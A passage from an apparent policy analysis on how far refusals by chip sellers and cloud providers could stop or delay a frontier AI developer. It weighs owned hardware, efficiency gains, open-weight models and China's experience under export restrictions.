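A developer that owns its machines can keep training after a cut-off, and execution drugs expire much sooner than chips become obsolete. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported in June that the price of servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in China, to as much as $82,000. Buyers would not pay that much if the chips were no longer useful.

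A cluster shrinks slowly without replacement chips. If 5 percent of the chips fail each year, 77 percent still work after five years. A bigger problem for the developer is that everyone else keeps buying chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate, a developer that owns 10 percent of it and can buy no more will own 4 percent after one year and 1.6 percent after two.

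A refusal to sell new chips would therefore do nothing to stop a dangerous training run next month. It would be more useful against the much larger models that developers might train in three years.

### Making do with less compute

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the amount required falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a model that takes 60,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 a year from now.

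Suppose a supplier cuts a developer's compute k-fold and its methods improve g-fold a year. After t years each chip achieves gᵗ times as much as before. The developer is back where it started when gᵗ = k, which gives

t = ln k / ln g

If methods improve sixfold a year (g = 6), developers can make up a tenfold cut in computing power in about 1.3 years (ln 10 / ln 6 = 2.30 / 1.79). The table also gives results for methods that improve only threefold a year.

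| Cut in compute | Improving sixfold a year | Improving threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 months | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 100-fold | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |

The slower rate may be more realistic for a developer under restriction, because finding better methods takes compute too. Researchers have to train many trial models, and the benefit of some ideas appears only at a large scale. A developer that lost nine-tenths of its machines would have to choose between running fewer experiments and training a smaller model. It could save some effort by copying published methods.

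Better methods would let the restricted developer recover its old abilities fairly quickly, but would not return it to the frontier, because rivals also improve during those 1.3 years. If rivals find better methods at the same rate and their compute stays constant, the restricted developer will always be 1.3 years behind. If their compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, their overall progress is 6 × 2.5, or 15-fold a year, while the restricted developer's is sixfold, so it falls about another four months behind each year.

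China provides a rough check on this calculation. By Epoch AI's count, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a sevenfold difference, for which the formula predicts a lag of about 1.1 years. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the best American ones, a shorter lag than predicted. Chinese developers may have narrowed the gap by renting compute abroad or learning from American models. National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute any one developer had.

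### Starting from someone else's model

A developer that can no longer train a large model could download one. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by a few months. Adapting a model takes far less compute than training one. A developer that lost nine-tenths of its compute could be working with a nearly current model within days, instead of waiting more than a year for better methods.

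Open weights help newcomers more than established companies. A frontier developer would keep its existing models after a cut-off, and these are probably better than anything it could download. Open weights would mainly help it keep up later, once other developers' free models had overtaken its own.

New open-weight models also depend on other developers having compute. Many Chinese developers train their models on machines rented abroad, a practice the November rule restricts. If the rule works as intended, new Chinese open-weight models may appear more slowly or fall further behind. Suppliers could not recall existing models, but a broad refusal could reduce the number and quality of new ones. Drug makers could not similarly limit the supply of rifles or nitrogen for executions.

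### A stop, a delay or a higher price

If one chip seller or cloud company refused to supply a frontier developer, the developer would most likely face a delay of a few months and higher costs. It would move to a competitor, and its wait would depend mainly on whether it could rent machines that were already running. The new supplier might well be less careful. A neocloud that badly needs customers may ask few questions about safety, and if its security were weak, the developer's models would be easier to steal. The first supplier would also be less able to see what the developer was doing, even though it had been worried about it.

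If all the large American suppliers refused together, the effect on a developer would depend on whether it owned its machines. A developer with its own data centres could keep training at about its present scale and would slowly fall behind. One that rented everything would have to stop large training runs almost at once, and could resume only if it found tens of thousands of chips at smaller cloud companies. This is the closest suppliers could come to stopping a developer completely. Drug makers never had that much power over a state with a cooperative pharmacist, but cloud companies would have it only if several large ones acted at the same time.

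China's experience suggests that even a long, government-backed restriction mostly causes delay and higher prices. Chinese developers pay several times the normal price for the newest chips, and they have kept training models close to the frontier. But the restrictions have had many gaps, including legal rental of chips abroad until November 2026, so a tighter cut-off might do more.

Such a delay becomes harder to maintain as methods improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a model that takes 38,000 H100s in 2026 would take about 6,300 in 2027 and 1,060 in 2028. The 2028 figure is roughly half the largest order the Chinese vendor described, so even small leaks of chips would matter a great deal by then. Suppliers could still stop a developer from building the newest frontier models, which would need more chips, but they could not keep it below the 2026 level for long.
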